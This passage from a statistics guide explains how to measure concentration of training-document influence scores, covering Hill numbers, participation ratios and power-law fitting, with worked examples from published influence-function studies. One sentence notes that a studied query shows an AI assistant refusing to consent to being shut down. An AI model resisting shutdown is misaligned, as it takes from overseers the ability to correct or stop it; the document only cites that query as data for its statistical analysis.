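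In the running example, the sum of squared shares is 0.40² + 0.20² + … + 0.01² = 0.228. If D documents had equal shares, each would hold 1/D, and the squares would add up to D × 1/D², or 1/D. Setting 1/D equal to 0.228 gives D = 4.39. By this statistic, influence in the example is as concentrated as if 4.39 documents had contributed equally and the rest had contributed nothing.

Any other power can take the place of the square. For D equal shares, the shares raised to the power q add up to D^(1 − q), and solving for D gives the Hill number of order q, named after the ecologist Mark Hill, who introduced the family in 1973:

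D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Here pᵢ is the share of document i. The formula is undefined at q = 1, where the exponent would be 1/0, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches e^H, where H is the Shannon entropy, −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ). The entropy measures the uncertainty about which document a randomly chosen unit of influence came from. As q grows without limit, the largest share dominates the sum and the Hill number approaches one over that share.

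| Order q | Effective number | Running example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Count of documents with non-zero shares | 10 | 10% (harmonic mean) |
| 1 | Exponential of the Shannon entropy | 6.09 | 16.4% (geometric mean) |
| 2 | One over the sum of squared shares | 4.39 | 22.8% (arithmetic mean) |
| Infinity | One over the largest share | 2.5 | 40% (the maximum) |

The last column follows *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), which derives each Hill number as one over an average share, with every share weighted by its own size. For order 2, if you pick a unit of influence at random, the document it came from holds 22.8 percent of the total on average.

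Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, also interpret the effective number as an average number of draws. If we draw pairs of documents at random, choosing both members in proportion to their shares, it takes 4.39 pairs on average to get one that contains the same document twice. For order infinity, we draw one document at a time, and it takes 2.5 draws on average to get the top document.

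Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) shows that as q rises, effective numbers stay constant if all the non-zero shares are equal and fall otherwise. If the top document holds a share p, the order-2 number lies between 1/p and 1/p², so a share of 40 percent puts it between 2.5 and 6.25. Martino and Elvira print the upper limit as 2/p, but the entropy inequality they start from gives 1/p². For example, if one document holds 10 percent of the influence and a million others divide the rest evenly, the order-2 number is almost 100, far above 2/p, which is 20.

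Inoua's variance-based replacement for the Gini is closely related to order 2. It equals 1 − D₂/n, or 0.561 in the running example.

### Pooling groups of documents

Suppose the influence on an output comes from m non-overlapping groups of documents, each with the same total influence and the same pattern of shares. Pooling the groups divides every share by m and leaves m copies of it, so the sum of the shares raised to the power q is m × m^(−q) = m^(1 − q) times the sum for one group. Raising that factor to the power 1/(1 − q) gives m. The effective number of the pool is therefore m times that of a single group for every order q, which is called the replication property. For example, two copies of the running example have an order-2 effective number of 8.77, which is twice the 4.39 for one copy, up to rounding.

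Raw entropy does not double when the number of contributing documents doubles. For the same two copies, it rises by only 38 percent, from 1.81 to 2.50. The sum of squares changes by the right factor but in the wrong direction, halving from 0.228 to 0.114. Some researchers subtract it from 1 to reverse the direction, but this is worse because the result barely changes once there are many documents. It is 0.999 for a thousand equal shares and 0.999999 for a million.

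Jost notes that most researchers would call a fall in a community's entropy from 4.5 to 4.1 small, but it corresponds to a fall from 90 effective species to 60. He also imagines two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no species shared. Each community has half of the pooled diversity, and dividing its effective number of species by the pooled number gives 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.85 with raw entropy. With one minus the sum of squared proportions it gives 0.99, which makes the two communities look nearly identical.

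Because of the replication property, the effective number depends on how the text is divided into passages. Jost notes that counting the males and females of every species as separate species doubles the diversity, provided they are equally numerous. Similarly, cutting every 512-token passage into two halves with equal influence would double the effective number of documents. Reports of an effective number therefore need to state the passage length. The number also doesn't account for similarity between documents, so two near-copies count as two contributors (a later section covers duplicates).

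The Gini-based number, n(1 − G), is not a Hill number, but Martino and Elvira show that it too doubles when the whole list doubles. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which adapts Hill numbers to measure the diversity of machine-learning datasets, cites a theorem by Leinster that only Hill numbers satisfy a particular list of requirements. One requirement, which the Gini-based number fails, is that the diversity of a whole should depend only on the diversity and size of its separate parts. For example, a group of two documents with scores of 50 and 50 and a group of three with scores of 60, 30 and 10 both have a Gini-based number of exactly 2. Pooling these two groups gives 3.8, while pooling two copies of the first group gives 4. With a Hill number, pooling two groups of equal total influence and equal effective number always gives twice that number, even if their scores follow different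 patterns.

### One statistic with many names

Researchers in several fields arrived at the order-2 number, usually under a different name. Martino and Elvira trace most of these connections.

| Field | What has a share | Sum of squared shares | One over the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | Species in a community | Simpson concentration | Inverse Simpson concentration |
| Economics | Firms in a market | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Numbers equivalent |
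| Finance | Securities in a portfolio | | Effective number of positions |
| Political science | Parties' votes | | Effective number of parties |
| Statistics | Weighted random samples | | Effective sample size |
| Physics | Places or states a particle can occupy | Inverse participation ratio | Participation ratio |

Competition authorities usually write market shares as percentages. On that scale, the running example has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,280, and the effective number of documents is 10,000 divided by the index.

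Physicists use "inverse participation ratio" for two different quantities. In *Inverse Participation Ratios in the XX spin chain* (2016) it is the sum, which runs from 1/D for a state spread evenly over D possibilities to 1 for a state confined to one. The documentation of *kdotpy* (2024), a program for simulating semiconductors, uses the term for the reciprocal of that sum, so a larger value means a more widely spread state. The inverse participation ratio for the running example could therefore be 0.228 or 4.39. The sum is never above 1 and the reciprocal is never below it, so any value other than 1 shows which definition was used.

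Another difference is harder to spot because it changes the shares themselves. A quantum state assigns an amplitude to each place where a particle might be, and the probability of finding it there is the square of the amplitude's size. These probabilities are the shares, so squaring a share means raising the amplitude's size to the fourth power. *Numerical aspect of large-scale electronic state calculation for flexible device material* (2018) writes the participation ratio both ways, with fourth powers of the amplitude and with squares of the density.

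Replacing amplitudes with influence scores in the fourth-power formula gives (Σs²)²/Σs⁴. For the running example this is 2,280²/2,741,604, or 1.90, less than half of the 4.39 that the ordinary shares give. The result is lower because squaring the scores raises the top document's share from 40 to 70 percent. It is a valid effective number for squared scores, but squared scores do not add up to a change in log-probability, so there is no reason to treat them as shares of influence. A paper that reports a participation ratio for influence should state which shares it uses.

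### An effective number of tokens

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied an order-2 measure to tokens within a passage rather than to documents. Their method can divide a passage's influence score among its tokens. They noticed that when nearly all of the influence came from very few tokens, the passage often seemed irrelevant to the query. They therefore calculated a ratio for each passage and marked passages with a ratio above 2/3 as spurious.

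The ratio is the L2 norm of the token scores (the square root of the sum of their squares) divided by their L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values). If each token's share is its absolute score divided by the L1 norm, then the square of the ratio is the sum of squared shares. The effective number is the reciprocal of that sum, so a ratio of 2/3 gives a sum of 4/9 and an effective number of 9/4, or 2.25 tokens. The rule flags any 512-token passage whose effective number is below 2.25. It would flag a passage in which two tokens have equal influence and the rest have none, but not one in which three tokens do.

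The limits on order 2 given earlier imply that every flagged passage has one token with more than 44 percent of the absolute influence, and that any passage in which one token has more than two thirds is flagged.

Grosse and colleagues left open whether these passages reflect errors in the calculation or real influence. Later work suggests that a few tokens can carry most of the useful information. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) taught models invented facts, so that the only possible sources were the documents stating them, and found that summing only the highest token scores in each document improved attribution. A stated fact may take up only a few tokens, so this result does not show that the passages Grosse and colleagues flagged reflect real influence, but it is a reason not to discard a passage for sparsity alone. With this partial sum, a document's score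 no longer estimates the effect of adding the whole document.

Dropping flagged passages can noticeably change how concentrated influence is across documents. If the top document in the running example were flagged and removed, the order-2 effective number would rise from 4.39 for all ten documents to 5.29 for the remaining nine. Researchers should therefore report whether they kept flagged passages.

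### Published effective numbers

No published study appears to report a participation ratio, or a Hill number of order 1 or above, for the influence of training documents. Dagli and colleagues' counts of non-zero scores are Hill numbers of order 0, though they do not use that name. These counts depend heavily on the sparsity penalty and count a document with a tiny score the same as the top-scoring one.

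The most similar measure to the effective number is the Top-1 Influence Margin in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025), which estimated influence by training 1,000 small models. The margin is the largest influence divided by the second largest. It is useful for detecting near-duplicates, which make influence more diffuse, but it doesn't depend on any of the smaller scores. The running example has a margin of 2, and so would a list with scores of 40 and 20 followed by a thousand scores of 1.

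Published top shares don't determine the order-2 effective number. In a scan of 5 million passages, Grosse and colleagues' highest figure was 52 percent of the influence for the top 1 percent of passages. The effective number could be as low as 4 if a single passage holds nearly all of that 52 percent, or as high as about 180,000 if influence is spread evenly within the top 1 percent and evenly outside it. Anyone who still has the scores could compute the effective number in one pass by keeping running sums of the scores and of their squares, then dividing the square of the first sum by the second.

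### Choosing the order

*BeDivFuzz* (2022), a paper on software testing, notes that researchers typically report orders 0, 1 and 2. It interprets order 1 as the number of "typical" types and order 2 as the number of common or dominant types. These conventions come from ecology, and not all of them suit influence scores. With influence functions, order 0 counts the documents with positive scores, and that count depends mainly on how many documents are scanned.

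Jost prefers order 1 because it weights each item exactly by its share, whereas lower orders favour rare items and higher orders favour common ones. That neutrality is less attractive when the small scores number in the millions and consist largely of noise. Suppose ten documents hold 5 percent of the influence each, and a million others divide the remaining half equally. The effective numbers are:

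- 1,000,010 at order 0
- 6,325 at order 1
- 40 at order 2
- 20 at order infinity

If the weak half came from two million documents instead, order 1 would rise to 8,944 while order 2 would stay at 40. Order 1 is therefore better for measuring how far influence extends into the long tail, if the scores there can be trusted, and order 2 is better for studying the strong contributors. Both tend to grow as more documents are scanned, and how much they grow depends on the tail, as a later section explains.

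None of the four figures is 10, even though ten documents have far more influence than the rest. An effective number is not the number of documents someone should read. Someone who read the top 40 documents in this example would cover barely more than half of the influence, and the last 30 of them would add almost nothing. A top-k share directly measures how much of the influence the top k documents cover.

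The weakness of high orders is that they depend on a few large scores. Suppose the top score in the running example should have been 20, but an estimation error doubled it to 40. Correcting the error would raise the order-1 number by 19 percent, from 6.09 to 7.24; the order-2 number by 35 percent, to 5.93; and the order-infinity number by 60 percent, to 4.

Experiments elsewhere do not point to a single best order. Martino and Elvira study importance sampling, which estimates averages from weighted random samples. There the effective number has a true value, which is the number of ordinary samples that would give an equally precise estimate. The best order was about 4 in one of their simulations and about 7.6 in another. Influence scores have no comparable true value. Martino and Elvira also applied effective numbers to a regression problem with 122 candidate variables, of which an earlier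 analysis had judged 16 relevant, 7 of them very relevant. Order 1 gave 10 variables, order 2 gave 5 and order infinity gave 3, so an effective number reported without its order could mislead by a factor of three.

### Plotting the whole profile

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, recommends comparing several orders. It also cautions against comparing datasets with different numbers of types, which for influence scores means scans of different sizes. Ecologists often plot the effective number against q and call the curve a diversity profile. A steep fall as q increases indicates that a few documents dominate, while a flat line means that all contributing documents have equal shares.

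Profiles also show whether a comparison between two queries depends on the order. As *Functional zoning of biodiversity profiles* (2023) explains, when two profiles cross, which one ranks as more diverse changes with q. The running example and the second list used earlier (30, 30, 30, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1) have profiles that cross:

| Order q | Running example | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
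| 1 | 6.09 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 3.68 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 3.51 |
| 4 | 3.32 | 3.45 |
| Infinity | 2.50 | 3.33 |

The second list is more concentrated at orders 1 to 3, and the running example, with its larger top share, is more concentrated at order 4 and above. Someone who reported only the usual orders 0, 1 and 2 would miss this reversal.

For a scan of millions of documents, the vertical axis should be logarithmic, since the value at order 0 would otherwise flatten the rest of the curve. A horizontal axis from 0 to about 5, with the value at infinity marked separately, covers most of the change in these two lists. If there is no room for a plot, the values at orders 1, 2 and infinity, plus the number of documents counted, summarize the curve reasonably well. All of these values require non-negative shares, so a report must also state how it treated negative scores, which a later section covers.

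## Fitting a power law to the highest scores

Top shares, the Gini coefficient and effective numbers describe only the scored documents, which may not include the most influential ones for a query. Unlike these statistics, a power law fitted to the highest scores gives an estimate of how many documents with a given influence a larger scan would find.

Scores have a power-law tail if, above some cut-off x_min, the chance that a document's score exceeds x is proportional to x^(−a). A smaller tail exponent a means a heavier tail, in which high scores become rare more slowly. Doubling the threshold x divides the number of documents above it by 2^a. In the running example, four documents score at least 10, two score at least 20 and one scores at least 40, which matches an exponent of 1.

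If φ is the fraction of scanned documents that score above the cut-off, a scan of M documents should contain about this many that score above x:

M × φ × (x/x_min)^(−a)

Suppose someone fits a power law to the top 500 scores in a scan of 5 million documents, so that φ is 1 in 10,000, and gets a tail exponent of 1.1. The chance that a document scores at least 20 times the cut-off is then 0.0001 × 20^(−1.1), or 3.7 in a million, so they would need to scan about 2.7 million documents to find ten that do. With a tail exponent of 2.1, they would need to scan 54 million.

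Grosse and colleagues used this method to decide how many passages an unfiltered scan should cover to find as many highly influential passages as their keyword search, which took less compute. For each query, they fitted a power law to the top 500 scores from a scan of just over 5 million passages, then calculated how many passages they would need to scan to find ten as influential as the keyword search's top ten. The number varied considerably between queries, but about 5 million was enough for most.

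The calculation assumes that the unscanned documents resemble the scanned ones and that the tail keeps its shape beyond the highest score seen so far. The second assumption is riskier. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) warn that two distributions can fit the observed data equally well and still make very different predictions far into the tail.

### Choosing the cut-off and estimating the exponent

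A power law cannot hold down to zero, so the first step is to choose a cut-off above which to fit it. A cut-off that is too low includes scores that don't follow the law, which biases the exponent, while one that is too high discards good data. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the estimated exponent quickly became inaccurate as the cut-off dropped below its true value, but did so only slowly as the cut-off rose above it, so it is safer to choose a cut-off that is slightly too high.

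The simplest cut-off is a fixed number of top documents, such as Grosse and colleagues' 500. Clauset and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off from the data. Their method fits a power law above each candidate cut-off, measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fit (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance), and keeps the cut-off where this distance is smallest. *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods* (Bauke, 2007) describes lowering the cut-off gradually and watching the estimated exponent. The estimate becomes more precise as more data enter the fit, then drifts once the cut-off passes the point where the power law stops holding.

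The second step is to estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed scores most probable. For continuous data such as influence scores, Clauset and colleagues give the formula

α = 1 + n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)]

Here n is the number of documents with scores at or above the cut-off, and x₁ to xₙ are their scores. The result, α, is the density exponent, which is 1 more than the tail exponent. The tail exponent is therefore n divided by the sum of the logarithms of each score's ratio to the cut-off, or 1 divided by the average logarithm.

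In the running example, six documents score at least 5. Their ratios to that cut-off are 8, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the logarithms of these ratios add up to 4.85. The tail exponent is 6/4.85, or 1.24, and the density exponent is 2.24.

The standard error of the estimate is approximately (α − 1)/√n. For 500 documents and a density exponent of 2.1, this is 1.1/22.4, or about 0.05. Ten documents are far too few, as the results for three cut-offs in the running example show:

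| Cut-off | Documents used | Density exponent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.57 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.24 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.92 | 0.96 |

Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations above the cut-off for a reliable exponent. They found that their method for locating the cut-off gave good results with about 1,000 observations, though the number depends on how abruptly the power law begins. By these rules of thumb, 500 scores are plenty for estimating an exponent above a known cut-off, but somewhat few for finding the cut-off.

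The standard error covers only random sampling, not errors in the influence scores or a badly chosen cut-off. To include uncertainty about the cut-off, Clauset and colleagues recommend drawing a new list of the same length at random from the original scores, with repeats allowed, and estimating both the cut-off and the exponent again. The spread of the results over about 1,000 such lists shows how uncertain each estimate is.

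The third step is to test whether a power law is plausible, because the formula returns an exponent for any list of scores. The next section covers these tests and the rival distributions.

Many researchers fit a straight line to a plot with logarithmic axes instead of using maximum likelihood. The accuracy of this method depends on what they plot. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 continuous values with a true density exponent of 2.5. Maximum likelihood gave 2.50. A line through a histogram gave 1.39 with bins of equal width and 1.19 with bins that widened towards the tail. A line through the ranked values gave 2.487, but this was off by more than 40 times its calculated error of 0.0003.

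Bauke repeated a similar test 500 times with whole-number data. Lines fitted to the cumulative distribution gave estimates that averaged 2.40 but had a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.016 for maximum likelihood. He explains that fitting a line this way assumes equal and independent errors at every point, but the errors grow towards the tail and neighbouring points on a cumulative curve share data.

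### Three exponents for the same tail

Researchers use at least three different exponents to describe power laws, often with the same letter for all of them. Adamic's *Zipf, Power-laws, and Pareto* shows that the three names in its title can refer to the same law, expressed in terms of either values or ranks.

The probability density of the scores, a smoothed histogram, is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the density exponent. Integrating the density above x gives the probability that a score exceeds x, which is proportional to x^(−(α − 1)). The tail exponent is therefore a = α − 1.

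The rank slope b describes how scores fall along the ranking. If the document at rank r has score x, then about r documents score at least x, and that number is proportional to x^(−a). Solving for the score gives x proportional to r^(−1/a), so b = 1/a.

The exponents also determine which averages are finite. The nth moment of a distribution is the average of x^n, so the first moment is the mean. The variance is finite only if the second moment is. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman shows that the nth moment is infinite when the density exponent is n + 1 or less.

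| | Density exponent α | Tail exponent a | Rank slope b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Density proportional to x^(−α) | Chance of exceeding x proportional to x^(−a) | Score at rank r proportional to r^(−b) |
| Equivalent | a + 1 | α − 1 | 1/a |
| Mean is infinite | 2 or less | 1 or less | 1 or more |
| Variance is infinite | 3 or less | 2 or less | 1/2 or more |
| Third moment is infinite | 4 or less | 3 or less | 1/3 or more |
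| Heavier tail | Smaller α | Smaller a | Larger b |

The scores in any scan have a finite variance, even if the power law fitted to them has an infinite one. Newman explains that one sample's variance is then a poor guide to another's, because an occasional huge value can dominate it. This affects the order-2 effective number of documents, which depends on the sum of squared scores. If the variance is infinite, a few of the largest scores largely determine that sum.

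The last row of the table is easy to misread. Grosse and colleagues plotted the fraction of passages above each score, while Ruis and colleagues plotted scores against ranks, which is essentially the same plot with the axes swapped. A steeper line therefore means a lighter tail in the first plot and a heavier tail in the second.

### The published exponents

Grosse and colleagues report exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for three queries to their 52-billion-parameter model, and state that all three fitted power laws have infinite variance. The exponent of 2.28 is for the query in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. They call the exponent α but are inconsistent about which exponent the symbol refers to.

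Their formula for the distribution gives the chance of exceeding x as (x/x_min)^(−α). This makes α a tail exponent, and since all three values are above 2, all three variances would be finite. But they also write that the nth moment is infinite when α is less than n + 1, which is the rule for density exponents. Under that rule, any value below 3 means infinite variance, as they state.

The density reading is more likely to be correct. The printed formula requires α to be greater than 1, which is necessary for a density exponent but not for a tail exponent. Grosse and colleagues also took their threshold for testing the fits from Clauset and colleagues, who use α for the density exponent and write the chance of exceeding x as (x/x_min)^(−α + 1). The simplest explanation is that the printed formula omits the "+ 1" by mistake.

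The two readings differ by exactly 1, which is about 20 times the standard error for the query with an exponent of 2.1, so sampling error is too small to confuse them. Anyone with the scores could check which reading is right by dividing the highest score by the 500th. Newman's rough rule is that the largest of n values is about n^(1/a) times the cut-off, where a is the tail exponent. The ratio should therefore be around 280 if the tail exponent is 1.1 and around 19 if it is 2.1. A single maximum varies a lot, but these two predictions are far apart.

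Ruis and colleagues published rank slopes, which they also call α. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the top 500 scores against the logarithms of their ranks. They then averaged the slopes by model, type of question and whether the model had answered correctly. The eight averages range from −0.32 to −0.38, and are negative because scores fall with rank. They correspond to tail exponents of about 3.1 to 2.6 and density exponents of about 4.1 to 3.6, so the variance is finite in every group.

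This conclusion depends little on the line fitting. The variance would be infinite only if the true slopes were at least 0.5 in magnitude, which would mean the fits understate them by a quarter to a third in every group. Even the steepest slope for a single question, −0.45, implies a tail exponent of 2.2 and a finite variance.

The two studies' results are compatible. The three exponents that Grosse and colleagues quote imply much heavier tails than Ruis and colleagues found, but they come from Grosse and colleagues' most extreme queries. Grosse and colleagues say that their remaining queries typically have infinite third or fourth moments, which under the density reading means tail exponents between about 2 and 4. Ruis and colleagues' averages fall in the middle of that range.

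In 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an exponent "close to 3" for influence on induction heads in four models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They don't say which exponent they mean. If it is a density exponent, the tail exponent is about 2, at the boundary between finite and infinite variance. If it is a tail exponent, the variance is clearly finite. It can't be a rank slope, because a slope of 3 would give an infinite mean. The top 10 percent of samples would then hold almost all of the positive influence, but the paper found that they held 50 percent or less.

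| Source | Reported value | Density exponent | Tail exponent | Rank slope | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, lowest value, read as a density exponent | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.91 | Infinite |
| The same value, read as a tail exponent | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.48 | Finite |
| Ruis and colleagues, steepest group average | −0.38 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.38 | Finite |
| Ruis and colleagues, shallowest group average | −0.32 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | Finite |
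| Chen and colleagues, read as a density exponent | About 3 | About 3 | About 2 | About 0.5 | Borderline |
| The same value, read as a tail exponent | About 3 | About 4 | About 3 | About 0.33 | Finite |

These exponents can be compared even though the studies measured influence in different units, because multiplying every score by the same number does not change the exponent.

### From an exponent to a top share and a Gini

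If every score followed the same power law, the exponent alone would determine the top shares and the Gini. This is the Pareto distribution from the section on the Gini coefficient. Newman derives the share held by the top fraction p of a population, which in terms of the tail exponent is

top-p share = p^(1 − 1/a)

The formula requires a tail exponent above 1. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite, and the share of any top group, however small, approaches 100 percent as the population grows.

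The Gini follows from the area under this curve. Because p counts documents from the highest score down, the curve is the Lorenz curve rotated by half a turn, and it lies above the diagonal instead of below it. The area under it is a/(2a − 1). Subtracting the 0.5 under the diagonal and doubling the result gives

Gini = 1/(2a − 1)

With these formulas, the two readings of Grosse and colleagues' exponents lead to very different pictures:

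| Published value | Top 1% share if density exponent | Gini if density exponent | Top 1% share if tail exponent | Gini if tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 66% | 0.83 | 9% | 0.31 |
| 2.28 | 37% | 0.64 | 8% | 0.28 |
| 2.57 | 19% | 0.47 | 6% | 0.24 |

For comparison, *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) calculates that the 80/20 rule, in which 20 percent of a population holds 80 percent of a resource, corresponds to a density exponent of 2.16. With a density exponent of 2.1, the distribution is slightly more unequal, and the top 20 percent holds 86 percent. Newman estimated almost the same exponent, 2.09, for the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003. If 2.1 were a tail exponent, the top 20 percent would hold only 43 percent.

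These shares are not estimates for the actual scans, because the formulas assume that the power law holds across all documents. Grosse and colleagues fitted only the top 0.01 percent of passages, and their exponent does not show how influence is distributed among the other 99.99 percent. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) avoids this problem in its examples by excluding datasets in which a power law is implausible over the full range.

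Ruis and colleagues' results show the mismatch. With their rank slopes, the formula predicts that the top 5 percent of documents with positive scores hold 13 to 16 percent of the positive influence, but the example figure they give from their data is 20 percent. For the same reason, Grosse and colleagues' measured top shares can't be used to decide between the two readings of their exponents. Those shares also come from a different model.

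Even where a power law holds across the whole range of scores, the formulas assume an infinite population. When the tail exponent is close to 1, the top share in a scan of a few million documents is usually lower than the formula predicts, for the same reason that the scan's Gini is usually too low.

It is safer to apply the top-share formula only within the fitted tail and to measure everything below the cut-off directly. Suppose the top 500 documents in a scan hold 5 percent of the influence. The fitted law then predicts how that 5 percent divides among them. With a tail exponent of 1.1, the top tenth of the group would hold 81 percent of it, or about 4.1 percent of the total. With an exponent of 2.1, they would hold 30 percent, or about 1.5 percent of the total. Confusing the two exponents still changes the answer by a factor of almost three, but neither answer requires assuming anything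 about the millions of documents outside the fit.

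## How power-law fits go wrong

The fitting formula produces an exponent for any list of scores, so an exponent can have a small standard error and still mean very little. Readers can usually find signs of the mistakes that cause this.

### Fitting a straight line to a log-log plot

A power law gives a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but other distributions can give a nearly straight one. Clauset and colleagues plotted 100 values each from a power law, an exponential and a log-normal, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. All three plots looked roughly straight. The usual measure of how well a line fits, r², does little to tell them apart, because a log-normal can stay close to a straight line over many powers of ten.

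The slope of the line can also be badly wrong. Goldstein, Morris and Yen (2004), in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, estimated the exponent in four ways, and repeated this 50 times.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the whole histogram | 1.59 | 0.18 |
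| Line through a histogram with logarithmic bins | 1.78 | 0.04 |
| Line through the first five points of the histogram | 2.50 | 0.05 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 | 0.02 |

Fitting a line through logarithmic bins is the most misleading method, because its estimates agree closely with one another but are 29 percent too low on average. Bauke tried to reproduce this result and found a bias of only about 5 percent. He suspects that the difference comes from how the bins are drawn, and such sensitivity is a reason to avoid the method.

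Fitting a line to ranked scores instead of binned ones usually gives a more accurate slope, but regression software still reports standard errors that are far too small. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2011) offer two corrections in *Rank − 1/2*. The first is to subtract one half from each rank before taking its logarithm, which removes most of the bias in small samples. The second is to replace the software's standard error with a × √(2/n), where a is the tail exponent and n is the number of documents in the fit.

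For the six highest scores in the running example, a line fitted to the unadjusted ranks gives a tail exponent of 0.80. Subtracting one half from each rank raises the exponent to 1.06, closer to the maximum likelihood estimate of 1.24. The standard error is about 0.6, so six documents are too few to tell which estimate is best.

The second correction also changes how we should read the line that Clauset and colleagues fitted through 10,000 ranked values. Their estimate missed the true exponent by 0.013, more than 40 times its calculated error. But the correct standard error is 0.021, so the estimate was fine and only its error bar was wrong. Maximum likelihood is still preferable, because fitting a line takes twice as many documents to reach the same precision.

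In 2024, Ruis and colleagues used plain ranks to fit lines to their top 500 scores. With 500 documents, this makes the slope only about 2 percent too steep, which would turn a true slope of −0.353 into −0.36. This bias is minor compared with the standard error of such a slope, which is about 0.023.

Noise in the scores may be more serious. The slope is steepest, at −0.45, for the question whose top document was the page about a lunar eclipse, but an error in that page's score is unlikely to be the reason. A fitted line gives the top document more than five times as much weight as maximum likelihood does, yet multiplying its score by ten would steepen the slope by only 0.025. An error would have to inflate the score several thousandfold to move the slope from −0.36 to −0.45.

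If noise caused the steep slope, it must have affected many documents. That is possible, since Ruis and colleagues noticed seemingly irrelevant documents more often in the larger model's rankings, and this ranking is one of them. The remedy is to read a sample of the documents in the fit and report the exponent with and without those that look spurious.

### Choosing the cut-off

Clauset and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off that gives the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the data and the fitted law. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, worked out how this method behaves.

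When data follow a power law throughout, the best choice is to keep every observation. The method often keeps fewer, because a smaller group of top values can match its own fitted curve unusually well by chance. In large samples, it discards more than a quarter of the data about 25 percent of the time, and more than half about 8 percent of the time. This makes the variance of the estimated exponent 88 percent higher than if all the data were kept, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that increase.

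The usual confidence intervals assume the cut-off is known in advance, so they leave out the extra uncertainty from estimating it. In simulations with 100 and 1,000 observations, 95 percent intervals missed the true exponent more than 8 percent of the time, instead of the expected 5 percent.

When a distribution changes gradually into a power law, the method tends to make the opposite mistake and set the cut-off too low. Drees and colleagues simulated networks modelled on real ones and estimated the exponent for the number of incoming links. The typical error was only 7 percent above the lowest achievable for networks modelled on links between pages at Baidu, a Chinese internet company. It was 50 percent above for networks modelled on Facebook wall posts, because the method kept an average of 1,857 observations when 523 would have been best. Influence scores probably also change gradually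 from noise to a tail, so the method may well set their cut-off too low.

Using a fixed number of documents, such as the top 500, avoids the random variation but is arbitrary. Clauset and colleagues mention two such rules from finance, which keep either the largest √n observations or the largest tenth. For a scan of 5 million documents, these would keep about 2,200 and 500,000.

A better check is to plot the estimated exponent against the cut-off and look for a plateau. Bauke tested this on 10,000 numbers from a distribution that was flat up to 5 and followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5 above it. The plot clearly showed both the exponent and where the power law began. In the running example, the estimated exponent keeps rising as the cut-off increases, though ten documents are too few to expect a plateau.

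For a real scan, researchers could report the exponents fitted to the top 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 documents, each with its standard error. These estimates share data, so a smooth drift can arise by chance. But if the exponent keeps changing by more than the standard errors can explain, no single value describes the tail.

### Treating a passed test as confirmation

A goodness-of-fit test asks whether the data are further from a power law than chance would explain. Clauset and colleagues recommend the following steps:

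1. Fit a power law to the data and measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.
2. Generate many artificial lists that follow the fitted law above the cut-off and resemble the real data below it.
3. Fit a new power law to each artificial list and measure its distance from its own fit.
4. Count the fraction of artificial lists with a larger distance than the real data. This fraction is the p-value.

They reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial lists are enough to estimate the p-value to within 0.01.

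The third step is easy to get wrong. Measuring every artificial list against the original fit makes the artificial distances too large, so the p-value is too high and bad fits pass. Published tables for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test cause the same problem, because they are valid only if the exponent was known before anyone saw the data. Goldstein and colleagues found this mistake in earlier research and calculated a corrected table, but it covers only data made up of whole numbers starting at 1. Influence scores are continuous, so their p-values have to come from simulation.

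In 2023, Grosse and colleagues tested the power laws they had fitted to the top 500 scores for eight queries:

| Query | p-value | Result at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.92 | Passes |
| Bullet | 0.69 | Passes |
| Paperclips, large version | 0.60 | Passes |
| Rot23 | 0.58 | Passes |
| Paperclips | 0.43 | Passes |
| Superintelligent | 0.10 | On the threshold |
| Objective | 0.01 | Fails |
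| Water | 0.01 | Fails |

They count two failures and conclude that a power law is reasonable for most queries. The "superintelligent" query could count as a third, since its published p-value is 0.1 after rounding and the rule rejects values of exactly 0.1. The two clear failures are unlikely to be due to chance. If all eight lists followed power laws and the tests were independent, two or more p-values of 0.01 or less would occur about 0.3 percent of the time.

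The "water" query, which fails the test, is also one of the three queries for which Grosse and colleagues report infinite variance, based on its exponent of 2.57. That conclusion depends on the power law continuing indefinitely, but the test rejects the law even within the observed scores. The other two queries, "shutdown" and the large version of "paperclips", pass the test.

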